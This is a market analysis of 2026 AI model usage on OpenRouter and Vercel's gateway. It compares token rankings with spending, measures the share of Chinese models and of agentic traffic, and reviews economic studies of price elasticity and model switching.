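These invented numbers are smaller than the averages for real agentic keys, which were 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request. They also show why input made up 99% of agentic tokens in October. If the model writes 200 tokens per turn, its output over the whole job is 20,000 tokens, about 0.3% of the total.

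Small differences in how an agent works can therefore change its token count a lot, even if nobody likes the model any more or less. A less capable model that needs 150 turns for the same job uses 12.7 million tokens, more than twice as many for 50% more turns. If the developer instead changes the software to cut the context back to 10,000 tokens after every 20 turns, the original 100 turns use 1.95 million tokens, a third of the original count.

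A token ranking is therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model. The 100-turn job adds as many tokens to a model's total as 1,700 average requests from human keys, so one developer running an agent can match 1,700 people who each ask another model a question.

In the last full week of November, human keys sent roughly 24 trillion tokens to all models combined, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone processed 100 trillion. If everyone typing into a chat window had used the same rival model, their tokens would still have come to less than a quarter of DeepSeek's total.

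A high rank mostly shows that a model is popular for long automated jobs. Agents' tokens represent real work, and somebody chose the model that did it. But agentic keys account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens, at 54% of spending in November.

### Applications that use Chinese models

Coding agents and general-purpose agents send most of the platform's traffic. 中财网's *中国AI模型份额暴增至61.5% Agent需求成新引擎* (2026), a summary of an investment research report, reports that agent and coding applications made up 19% of applications but used 81.2% of tokens. Coding agents read a project's files, edit them, run tests and try again. Yang's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (2026) gives OpenClaw as an example of an autonomous agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on its user's own computer.

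The 81.2% covers models from every country, so it doesn't directly show what people use Chinese models for. Dataconomy reported in February that programming and agent workflows were driving the use of Chinese models.

By OpenRouter's figures, agentic keys sent at least 64% of the listed Chinese models' tokens from 2 to 29 November, and probably a good deal more. Those models had about 59% of the platform's tokens over the four weeks, while non-agentic keys sent 21% of all tokens. Even if all of that 21% went to the Chinese models, the other 38 percentage points of their share must have come from agentic keys. A year earlier, roleplay and chat had dominated DeepSeek's traffic.

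By the same calculation, agents sent at least about half of the tokens on all other models, so the minimums don't prove that Chinese models depend on agents more than American ones do. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer and a researcher on the 2025 study, says they do. He says Chinese models are widely used because US companies use them disproportionately in agent workflows. Clark gave no figure, but he can see the logs, so his account is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

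The timing also fits, since agents used more tokens than humans for the first time on 6 February 2026, and the listed Chinese models first overtook the US ones in the week beginning 9 February. But MiniMax M2.5 took first place that same week, so a good new model could also explain the change. The two explanations could both be right, because people running agents have large token bills and a strong reason to try a cheaper model.

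### The share of US companies' tokens

Many reports say that Chinese models now process more than half of the tokens US companies send through OpenRouter, but these reports are less consistent than they look. If the claim is true, it would rule out the simplest objection to the ranking, which is that it mainly reflects Chinese developers using Chinese models.

The US broadcaster CNBC reported in early July that the share had been above 30% in every week since 8 February and had reached 46% at its highest. It had averaged 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The website Human Progress republished the passage in its original wording, and Quartz (2026) repeats the figures.

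CNBC very probably got its figures from OpenRouter, since the public ranking has no breakdown by customer. 许's fuller Chinese account, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, also quotes Justin Summerville of OpenRouter's data and analytics team, another of the researchers on the 2025 study.

Higher figures for Chinese models' share of U.S. business token usage on OpenRouter appeared later in July. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a short chart note from Wallstreetcn's Chinese site, put the share at a record of about 58%, citing OpenRouter's latest data. Fortune (2026) repeated the 58% figure in August, dating it to mid-July. The most recent figure is Bloomberg's "roughly 60%", which reached other outlets through eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) on 24 July. eWeek also cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July from GuruFocus,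 a financial data site.

| Period | Chinese models' reported share of US companies' tokens | Origin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | CNBC | Human Progress |
| Twelve months to early February 2026 | 11% | CNBC | Human Progress |
| 8 February to early July 2026 | Above 30%, peak 46% | CNBC | Quartz |
| First week of July | 63% | GuruFocus | eWeek |
| Mid-July | 58% | OpenRouter data | 华尔街见闻 |
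| Late July | Roughly 60% | Bloomberg | eWeek |

These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. If the share peaked at 46% in CNBC's data and then reached 63% in the first week of July, it rose 17 points almost at once. But the listed Chinese models' share of the whole platform rose only about six points between the last week of June and the first week of July, and didn't rise at all if Owl Alpha counts as Chinese in June. 华尔街见闻 also calls 58% a record, even though it says Chinese models' share had briefly reached 63% at the start of the month.

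Some of the later reports may have presented a share for all OpenRouter customers as the share for US companies. The research report that 中财网 summarises puts Chinese models at 61.5% of the platform's tokens in July, which is very close to the disputed numbers. It's also possible that CNBC and Bloomberg received data with different definitions of a US company.

CNBC's range is therefore the safer evidence. Between February and early July, US companies on OpenRouter sent from just under a third to almost half of their tokens to Chinese models. It is plausible that they have sent a majority since then, given how much the Chinese share of the platform has grown, but the reports for July don't establish it. The newest of those reports dates from when the platform handled 58 trillion tokens a week, less than a quarter of its volume at the end of November.

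These figures are all shares of tokens, so a few companies with large fleets of agents could produce a 58% share even if most US companies and their employees didn't use Chinese models.

Even so, US companies don't seem to use Chinese models much less than other customers do. If US companies sent 40% of the platform's tokens in July, and 58% of those went to Chinese models, then everyone else would have sent about 64% of theirs to Chinese models, given the overall Chinese share of 61.5%. Customers in China probably add to the Chinese lead, but they wouldn't be the main reason for it.

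### What a billing address can show

All of this depends on knowing which customers are American. Aubakirova and colleagues assigned each account to a region by its billing location, because records based on internet addresses are often imprecise or anonymised. OpenRouter probably does something similar for the US company figures it gives to the press, though the news reports don't describe the method.

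The 2025 study found that more than half of usage came from outside the United States. North America accounted for less than half of spending in most weeks, and Europe's share ranged from the mid-teens to the low twenties in percent. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%. If Asian customers prefer cheaper models, Asia's share of tokens may have been larger than its share of spending. These figures are also a year old, and the platform has grown more than fortyfold since.

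Asia includes far more than China, so the language of prompts is another clue to the number of Chinese customers. In the 2025 study, only 5% of tokens were in simplified Chinese, against 83% in English. The 5% figure probably undercounts Chinese customers, because programmers everywhere write code with English keywords and many agents come with English instructions.

Billing location can be a wrong guide to where requests come from. A Chinese company that pays through a subsidiary in Singapore or California is counted as foreign, as is a developer in China who buys access from a foreign reseller. Requests from an American company's engineers in India count as American. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that third-party billing and shared company accounts weaken the method, but they don't estimate how often it fails.

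As a rough calculation, suppose the 58% is accurate for tokens labeled "US", but some of those tokens came from Chinese customers who used only Chinese models. The true share for US companies would be 50% if those customers accounted for 16% of the "US" tokens, and 30% if they accounted for 40%.

An error of 16% is conceivable, especially if a few large resellers have American billing addresses, but an error of 40% would mean that the method hardly worked. So hidden Chinese customers could plausibly turn a reported majority into a minority, but they are unlikely to account for most of the Chinese model use attributed to US companies.

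A billing address also doesn't identify the people an application serves, who may live far from where the company that chose the model pays its bills. If an American start-up sells a writing assistant to customers in Brazil and Indonesia, all of its tokens count as American.

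## Spending records: who is paid

Tokens used by agents cost much less than other tokens, and Chinese models process a lot of them, so leading in token usage may bring in little money. According to OpenRouter's annual study, open-weight models processed 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending.

### The price gap

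Those two shares imply that the average closed token cost roughly eight times as much as the average open-weight token. Suppose OpenRouter processed 100 tokens that week and charged $100 for them, and take "nearly three quarters" as 74%. The 27 closed tokens then cost $74, or $2.74 each, and the 73 open-weight tokens cost $26, or $0.36 each.

The price gap was probably wider two weeks later, when open-weight models had 78% of tokens. If closed models still took 74% of spending, their tokens cost about ten times as much as open-weight tokens. EconoTimes reports an average price of $0.14 per million paid tokens for that week, so closed models would have cost about $0.47 per million and open-weight models about $0.05.

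This gap is in the average price customers paid, which depends on how they use a model as well as on its list price. A model that agents use mostly to reread cached text has a low average price even if its list price is ordinary. In the week of 9 November, the average price per million tokens was $0.12 on agentic keys and $0.41 on human keys. In early January, the agentic price had been higher, at $1.00 against $0.82.

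Free use may also widen the gap. If the 73% includes free versions of open-weight models, the average understates what paying customers spent on them.

Between the first full week of January and the week of 23 November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84%. EconoTimes reports that most of this fall came from changes in how customers used models, and a smaller part from providers cutting prices. In other words, the main cause was customers moving work to cheaper models and cheaper kinds of tokens.

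### Open-weight models and Chinese models

OpenRouter divides models into open-weight and closed, which doesn't quite match the division between Chinese and American models, because some American models are open-weight, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron. Nemotron 3 Ultra alone probably accounted for about 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 16-22 November.

Some Chinese models are closed, and Qwen3.6 Plus, the most used Chinese model that week in April, may have been one of them. Tunguz describes Qwen as Alibaba's open-weight family, but Alibaba doesn't release the weights of every Qwen model, and Qwen3.6 Plus was probably available only as a hosted service.

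By November, the Chinese and open-weight categories overlapped heavily. In the week of 9 November, the listed Chinese models had about 61% of all tokens, and open-weight models of every origin had 73%. Smaller Chinese models and open-weight models developed elsewhere made up the other 12 percentage points.

If the listed Chinese models cost roughly the same per token as the average open-weight model, their 61% of tokens brought in about 22% of spending. Their true share could be lower, because several of the largest are cheap "Flash" versions, but more expensive Chinese models outside the list would add to the country's total. It therefore seems plausible that Chinese models received around a fifth to a quarter of spending, while processing a clear majority of tokens.

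### What a trillion tokens cost in April

A large lead in tokens can bring in little money if the model's price is low. In early 2026, MiniMax M2.5, the Chinese model that led the ranking in February, had a list price of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, according to Dataconomy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, according to Tunguz.

Suppose a customer sends each model a trillion tokens of agentic work, 99% of it input, with no caching discount:

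| | MiniMax M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 990 billion input tokens | $297,000 | $4,950,000 |
| 10 billion output tokens | $11,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $308,000 | $5,200,000 |

The Claude bill is 17 times as large, so MiniMax M2.5 would need to process 17 trillion tokens to bring in as much money as Opus does with one trillion.

Some published comparisons exaggerate the price difference. Yang reports that Claude Opus costs more than 170 times as much as DeepSeek V3.2, based on prices of $75 and $0.42 per million output tokens. Opus 4.6 cost $25, or about 60 times as much as DeepSeek V3.2. Input prices also affect an agent's bill much more than output prices do, as the table shows.

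Hardly anyone pays the full list price for agentic work. YipitData, which tracks companies' cloud spending, says actual prices differ from posted ones partly because of caching and the mix of input and output. If 90% of the input in the example is cached at a tenth of the usual price, the Opus bill falls from $5.2 million to about $1.2 million, and the MiniMax bill falls to about $67,000. Both customers save more than three quarters, and the ratio between the bills hardly changes.

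The same method gives a rough value for the Chinese models that held the top six places in April. The free version of Qwen3.6 Plus brought in no money. The preview version may also have been free, and the table below assumes it was. The other four models were probably the previous week's leaders, so the table divides the remaining 6.72 trillion tokens among them in that week's proportions.

Codesota's *One year of weekly token data* (2026) gives a combined price of about $1.50 per million tokens for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. The table applies MiniMax M2.5's rate to the other three.

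| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Assumed price per trillion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | 4.6 | $0 | $0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus Preview | 1.64 | $0 | $0 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | about 3.3 | $1.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Step 3.5 Flash, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 | about 3.4 | $0.31 million | $1.0 million |
| All six | 12.96 | | about $6 million |

Nearly half of the headline 12.96 trillion tokens may therefore have earned nothing, and the rest were worth about $6 million before caching discounts. Claude Opus 4.6 would have earned that much from 1.2 trillion tokens. The preview version would add between $0.5 million and $2.5 million if customers paid for it at one of the two rates in the table.

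The listed US models processed 3.03 trillion tokens that week and would have matched $6 million at an average of $2 per million tokens, well under half of what Opus cost. Opus was the most expensive of Anthropic's main models, so this doesn't prove that the US models earned more, but it makes a Chinese lead in revenue much less likely than it would seem from the four-to-one token ratio.

Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* shows a similar pattern in its estimates for the same spring. It analysed 30 applications that used 35.56 trillion tokens in 30 days. MiMo-V2-Pro accounted for the most tokens, 5.49 trillion. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by cost, at $25.1 million, but only about fourth by tokens, with 2.4 trillion.

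Codesota's dollar figures are probably too high. Its estimate for Opus comes to about $10 per million tokens, which is the list price if a quarter of the tokens were output. If 1% were output, the 2.4 trillion tokens would have cost about $12.5 million, still more than the $8.2 million that Codesota's rate gives for MiMo, the model with the most tokens. The $1.50 rate for MiMo may be too high for the same reason, which would make the April top six worth even less than $6 million.

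### Spending by task

OpenRouter also ranks models by their share of spending on particular tasks. The largest task, software implementation (writing code), accounted for 16.2% of the platform's spending in November. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came second with 10.1%.

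DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 ranked first by token usage on OpenRouter in the week of 16-22 November, with 31% of all tokens. Kimi ranked second by spending on software implementation, so DeepSeek's model can have received no more than 10.1% of that spending. Among Chinese models, a different one therefore earned the most from this work.

Opus accounted for 22% of spending on software implementation, which is 3.6% of all spending on the platform. Kimi accounted for 10.1%, or 1.6% of all spending. More than two thirds of the spending on the task went to other models, which could be American or Chinese.

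### Vercel's gateway

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, also has records of both tokens and spending from AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter that routes tens of trillions of tokens a month. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 29% of the tokens in June and just under 4% of the spending.

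This is closer to a split by country than OpenRouter's, because Vercel counts as open-weight only four developers, all Chinese, that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The count leaves out Alibaba, Xiaomi and StepFun, as well as Chinese models run by other companies, so it understates the use of Chinese models. It can't understate spending on them by much, though, because four American developers took 95% of June spending.

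Vercel calculates spending by valuing every request at the developer's published list price, because some customers use their own accounts with a developer and may have negotiated discounts. This makes spending comparable across customers, but it doesn't measure what they actually paid.

| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
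|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 61% |
| May | – | under 4% | 65% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | – | – |

In April, when Chinese models held OpenRouter's top six places, Google's models led Vercel's gateway with nearly 40% of tokens, and DeepSeek had less than 1%. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* ranked Anthropic first by spending. Vercel's count omits the developers of several models that led OpenRouter that week, but with Google alone at nearly 40%, any Chinese lead on Vercel's gateway must have been much smaller than the one on OpenRouter.

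DeepSeek then grew quickly without earning much. Its share of tokens jumped to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). By July it had a quarter of all tokens. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that month, while Anthropic took more than 80% of the spending.

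Open-weight developers began to earn more in July, when their share of spending more than doubled, from just under 4% to 8.6%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that more than 90% of the increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai. Their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved, although it had by far the most tokens of the four.

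The price gap on Vercel's gateway is similar to OpenRouter's. Tokens from all other models cost about ten times as much as tokens from the four Chinese developers in June, and about six times as much in July. The average price of a token fell 13.6% in July, and Vercel found that the entire drop came from customers changing their mix of models.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models reached 56% of Vercel's tokens in August, while the average price per token fell another 23.2%. The open-weight share rose 20 percentage points in a month, which is surprisingly large, and a change in how Vercel counts tokens could explain some of the rise.

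The exception is video, where Chinese developers took about two thirds of video spending on Vercel in June and about 70% in July, with ByteDance's Seedance in first place. Token rankings don't include this spending because customers don't pay for video by the token. Chinese developers can lead in revenue where they sell the more expensive product. In June, Seedance took 49% of the spending with about a third of the videos, while xAI's cheaper Grok Imagine took 19% with 42% of the videos.

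### What spending misses

Counting dollars gives more weight to expensive models, much as counting tokens gives more weight to models that need many steps or write long answers. Suppose a company moves a job that uses a trillion tokens a month from Claude Opus 4.6 to MiniMax M2.5 and finds the results just as good. At the list prices above, it saves $4.9 million a month, and the recorded spending on the job falls by 94% even though the same work gets done.

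A model with a small share of spending can therefore still benefit users a lot, and a free model adds nothing to spending however much it benefits them. Spending records can't measure this benefit because it depends on what customers would otherwise have bought. Some of the work that agents now do at $0.05 per million tokens would probably not be worth doing at $0.47.

OpenRouter's figures for paid use also leave out a lot of traffic. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) lists the exclusions as subscriptions, free models, resellers, OpenRouter's internal accounts and customers who use their own API keys from a developer.

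Neither measure counts customers. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran such a model in production. The customer count is broader than the token count, since it includes Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS regardless of who hosts them. A minority of companies must have sent most of the open-weight tokens, unless smaller customers used these models far more than enterprises did.

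Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* give the share of teams that used each model between mid-August and mid-November. Four of the top six were Claude models, led by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 15.8%, and none of the six was from DeepSeek. A team that tries a model once counts as much as one that runs it all day, so this measure has its own bias towards models that many teams use a little.

### Whether a token lead brings revenue

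American developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell sharply in 2026, but they took in far more money than before. Total spending grew 8.4-fold from early January to late November. Closed models received 74% of the November total, so spending on them grew at least about sixfold, even if they had received all the spending in January. American developers' tokens grew roughly fifteenfold between the start of December 2025 and late November 2026, while their share fell from 69% to 22%.

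The developer of an open-weight model may not receive the money spent on it. When an American inference provider runs a DeepSeek model, the customer pays that provider, and whether DeepSeek gets a share depends on the licence. Most open-weight licences let others run the model without paying the developer. The quarter of spending on OpenRouter that went to open-weight models is therefore the most their developers could have earned there.

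The sums are also modest. At the average price of $0.14 per million, the 250 trillion tokens processed in the week of 23 November would have cost customers $35 million. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 100 trillion of those tokens, which would come to about $5 million at the average open-weight price, shared among all the companies that run it. The investor Guo Tao, quoted in the China.org.cn article, argues that to become profitable, Chinese companies need to move beyond competing on low prices and into services such as private installations and industry-specific products.

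Total spending on OpenRouter may not keep growing either. EconoTimes reports that paid tokens rose 39% in the four weeks to mid-November from the previous four weeks, while spending was flat. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, interprets this as a sign that the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people use as prices fall, is moving "ever closer to zero".

When the price elasticity of demand is about 1, spending stays flat as prices fall because the extra use cancels out the lower price. At zero, customers would buy no more tokens as prices fell, and spending would drop as fast as the price. OpenRouter measured elasticity at 1.2 for the fourth quarter up to 16 November, down from 5.5 in the second quarter. Customers were still buying many more tokens as prices fell, but developers as a group were earning little more from them.

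OpenRouter's income also depends on spending. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that its revenue per token fell about 60% between March and July, as Chinese models passed half of usage and token volume nearly tripled. Those figures imply that revenue grew by about a fifth, but the same article puts revenue growth at 29% a month for four months, which would nearly triple it. A fall in revenue per token is plausible, but this inconsistency makes the 60% estimate hard to rely on.

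Most of the money in the industry is spent outside OpenRouter. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites Anthropic's IPO filing, which puts the company's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about $630 million a week, roughly 18 times the most that OpenRouter's customers could have spent on all models in the last full week of November.

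## Price, free access and new releases: studies of why users switch

Nearly half of the tokens behind the April headline came from free models. Usage before and after that week gives some idea of whether developers were moving to Chinese models or mostly using one while it was free. Economists have also used OpenRouter's data to estimate how much prices and new releases affect developers' choices.

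### The free Qwen models in April

OpenRouter's listing for Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (*Qwen*, 2026) gives a release date of 30 March and a price of $0 for input and output. OpenRouter added the free version of Qwen3.6 Plus on 2 April, so both versions were free in the record week. Both also accepted prompts of up to a million tokens, which suits agents.

The date free access ended is less clear. AI Viewer's *Qwen* (2026), a model directory page, still listed the price as $0 when it was last updated on 8 April. Digital Applied's *Free AI Models You Can Use Right Now* (2026), a marketing blog post of 12 April, also calls Qwen3.6 Plus free. But its information may have been out of date, because the weekly usage it gives for the model, 1.64 trillion tokens, was the preview version's total for the record week. By the week of 13-19 April, neither version was in the top nine.

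Use of the free version probably dropped before 8 April, even if the listed price was still zero. The free version processed 4.6 trillion tokens in its first four days, or 1.15 trillion a day. At that rate, it would have processed about 3.5 trillion from 6 to 8 April. All the listed Chinese models together processed only about 5.83 trillion that week, which would leave at most 2.4 trillion for the others. Yet the others processed 4.44 trillion the following week. Tighter limits on free requests could explain an early drop.

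The loss of both Qwen versions explains at most 73% of the two-week fall in the listed Chinese total. Other Chinese models account for the rest, and their listed total fell by a third. Some of these models may also have been ending promotions, but the evidence is weak. Digital Applied lists Step 3.5 Flash as free and says Xiaomi and MiniMax charged little or nothing, but Codesota gives a price of about $1.50 per million tokens for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro.

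Most of Qwen's tokens seem to have been extra use, rather than work that developers moved from other models. OpenRouter's other models processed 22.7 trillion tokens in the week before the two Qwen versions arrived, 20.8 trillion in the record week and at most 20.6 trillion in the week of 13-19 April. If developers had moved most of Qwen's work from other models, the other models' total should have risen by several trillion tokens when Qwen's users left, but it did not rise.

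The platform had been growing by 2 to 4 trillion tokens a week in March, so Qwen may have displaced more work than the fall of 1.9 trillion tokens suggests. Qwen3.6 Plus was also both new and free, and we can't tell from its rise how much each of these attracted users.

Still, there is little sign that the April record reduced the use of American models, since the listed US total barely changed when Qwen arrived.

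### Other free and discounted launches

A stealth model, possibly Space Bunny Alpha, probably led the ranking at the start of October. Its users seem to have stayed on OpenRouter. In the week when its tokens apparently disappeared from the count, the platform's total grew slightly and the listed Chinese total rose by 29 trillion tokens. Either the users moved to other Chinese models, or the developer relaunched the model under its own name.

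A price rise didn't drive most users away from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) report in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that DeepSeek raised the model's promotional launch price in August, once developers had adopted it. V4 Flash's weekly tokens, counting both of its releases, still more than doubled between August and early September, though the second release and the platform's growth contributed to the increase.

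American developers have used free launches too. OpenAI temporarily offered a version of GPT-4.1 for free on OpenRouter as Optimus Alpha, as Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues note in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). In late November 2025, xAI made a model free in some consumer applications, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast led the ranking in the week of 1 December.

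Free access could also make it cheap for a developer to deliberately inflate its own model's ranking, because it could send the model requests at no charge. Charging for the model wouldn't fully prevent this, because a developer that was also the inference provider would get most of the money back, losing only OpenRouter's fee and the cost of computing.

Such requests look the same as ordinary ones in token totals. But a capable free model that accepts very long prompts would attract a lot of agentic traffic anyway, so they aren't needed to explain the April figures.

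### What price elasticity measures

Economists calculate price elasticity by dividing the percentage change in use by the percentage change in price. Suppose a provider cuts its price by 10%, from $1.00 to $0.90 per million tokens, and use rises by 5%, from 100 million tokens to 105 million. The elasticity is −0.5, and revenue falls from $100 to $94.50. If use instead rises by 20%, to 120 million tokens, the elasticity is −2 and revenue grows to $108.

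Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the price of each model on OpenRouter against its usage in 2025 and found an almost flat line. A model that cost 10% less was used only about 0.5-0.7% more. They concluded that demand responds little to price.

Comparing different models doesn't show that price has little effect on usage, because the more expensive models are often better. Suppose a good model costs $2 per million tokens and a weak one costs $0.20, and each processes a trillion tokens. On a plot of usage against price, the line through these two points is flat, but many of the weak model's users might switch if the good one cost $1. The difference in quality hides the effect of price.

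The study's examples show how much quality can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost an average of $1.96 per million tokens, compared with $0.05 for Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B, but was used about 9,000 times as much.

### Estimates of the effect of price

Demirer and colleagues dealt with the quality problem by comparing inference providers that ran the same open-weight model. Their data have 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's tokens for one model on one day. They estimated an elasticity of −0.55 without adjusting for differences between models. The estimate doubled to −1.11 when they compared only providers of the same model on the same day and allowed for lasting differences between providers.

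The standard error on that estimate is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.7 to −1.5. The estimate also partly reflects OpenRouter's routing system, which favoured the cheapest provider at the time. A price cut could therefore bring a provider more traffic without any customer choosing to switch.

OpenRouter's newer routing rules should weaken that link between price and traffic, but they have little direct effect on the model ranking. They affect which provider runs a model more than which model a customer chooses.

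Zhang and colleagues studied how users choose between models, using weekly OpenRouter data for 358 versions from February 2024 to October 2026. After adjusting for capability, speed and other characteristics, they estimated a price elasticity of about −0.7 for the typical version, meaning that a 1% higher price went with a share of tokens about 0.7% lower.

They warn that this still compares models rather than measuring a response to price changes. They had hoped to use DeepSeek's release of V3 and R1 in January 2025, at about a tenth of established models' prices, as an outside shock, but the established models' prices hardly changed. The same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, so the result wasn't specific to the DeepSeek launch.

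An elasticity of −0.7 is also hard to reconcile with how companies set prices. A developer could raise its price by 10%, lose less than 7% of its tokens and earn more money while doing less work. Zhang and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about −0.87 from changes in versions' own prices. Developers' profit margins imply −1.4 to −1.9.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Extra tokens if the price halves | Source |
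|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, with no adjustment for quality | −0.05 to −0.07 | 4-5% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Different models and providers on the same day | −0.55 | 46% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Providers of the same model on the same day | −1.11 | 116% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Different versions, adjusted for capability | about −0.7 | 62% | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same version before and after a price change | about −0.87 | 83% | Zhang and colleagues |

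Even the better estimates mostly measure how tokens move between sellers. If one provider halves its price and its traffic doubles, much of the added traffic comes from other providers, and total use may grow only a little. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be much closer to zero than −1.11, at least in the short run.

OpenRouter's own elasticity figure for the whole platform, 1.2 in the fourth quarter of 2026, is weak for a different reason: new customers and the spread of agents would have increased usage even at constant prices. Attributing all of the 52-fold growth in paid tokens during 2026 to lower prices would imply an elasticity of about 2.2, which would overstate the effect of price.

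### Why cheap open models had few users in 2025

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models processed nearly 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their research, even though open-weight models cost 87% less to run. The open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release. Nagle (2025) argues in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that organisations lose value by overlooking open models.

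That assumes the performance scores include everything users care about. Demirer and colleagues found almost the same discount between open and closed models with equal benchmark scores. They suggest that use of open models may be low because the benchmarks miss real differences in capability, or because users worry about privacy, customer support or an unfamiliar brand. Their data can't show which matters more.

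The preference for closed models didn't last. Aubakirova and colleagues had described open models' share of about 30% as an equilibrium, but that share had reached 78% by the week of 23 November 2026. Price alone can't explain the surge, because open models were already much cheaper in 2025. OpenRouter says only a few developers had models good enough for demanding agentic work in January and February, and open-weight models caught up during the year.

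Estimates by Zhang and colleagues show how a smaller gap in quality could have such a large effect. The researchers combine many benchmark scores into one capability scale. An increase of one standard deviation on that scale, about a year's progress by the best models, multiplies a version's share of tokens by about 15, while halving the price multiplies it by only 1.6.

By these estimates, a 90% discount makes up for being about seven months behind the best models. Users would therefore prefer a model at that discount to an expensive leading one if it were three months behind, but not if it were a year behind. The seven-month figure is rough, and it would be higher if users respond more strongly to price than Zhang and colleagues' main estimate implies.

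This suggests that Chinese models gained users in 2026 because they became good enough for their low prices to matter. Closed models still receive most of the money, as they did in 2025.

### Who loses users when a new model arrives

A new model's usage can come from its developer's older models, from rival models or from work new to the platform. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three launches.

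When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of rival models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, quickly became heavily used without visibly reducing use of its competitors. The free Qwen models launched a year later also seem to have added more usage than they took from other models.

The third launch shows that a free model doesn't always get the most use. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter for free, with limits on how much developers could use it. It scored 72.9% on a coding test, against 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode, but developers still used Claude more. The limits may partly explain this. Developers may also have valued qualities that the test didn't measure, or had tools that worked better with Claude.

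Demirer and colleagues later examined six launches and again found that new Claude Sonnet models mainly replaced older ones. If that were still the general pattern, a cheap Chinese model would have difficulty taking Claude's users.

Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite over a longer period. They studied "frontier" versions, which ranked in the top tenth by capability when they launched. About four fifths of the share that these versions lost in their first year went to newer models from other developers, and 10-14% went to newer models from the same developer. The second figure rises to about a third if users prefer to stay with the same developer.

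The two results may differ because the first uses data from only a few weeks around each launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost most of its share in the month after its successor was released, but the typical leading model declines in steps over many months as one rival after another appears.

About 1.8 new models a day joined OpenRouter in 2026, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one release. Zhang and colleagues found that a version's share of revenue fell by an average of 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release, and by 21% in the few four-week periods with no such release. Anyone comparing a version's share before and after a rival's release would therefore attribute to the rival a decline that would mostly have happened anyway.

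Zhang and colleagues calculate the four-fifths figure by assuming that models at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices have a constant appeal to users. The figure stays between 76% and 90% for minimum ages from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% at 52 weeks. It also comes from only 28 versions. Rivals probably take most of the lost share, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

### How long users stay with a model

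A frontier version's share of paid revenue on OpenRouter halves within about twelve weeks, counting from its fourth week on the platform. After a year, about 4% of its fourth-week share is left. Revenue fell much less because spending on the platform grew so fast. The typical version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than at the start.

Users replace models much faster for some tasks than for others. A frontier version's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks, while its share of roleplay tokens takes 29 weeks to halve. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline during the first year. Most agentic traffic on OpenRouter comes from coding and general-purpose agents, so the users who switch fastest count heavily in the ranking.

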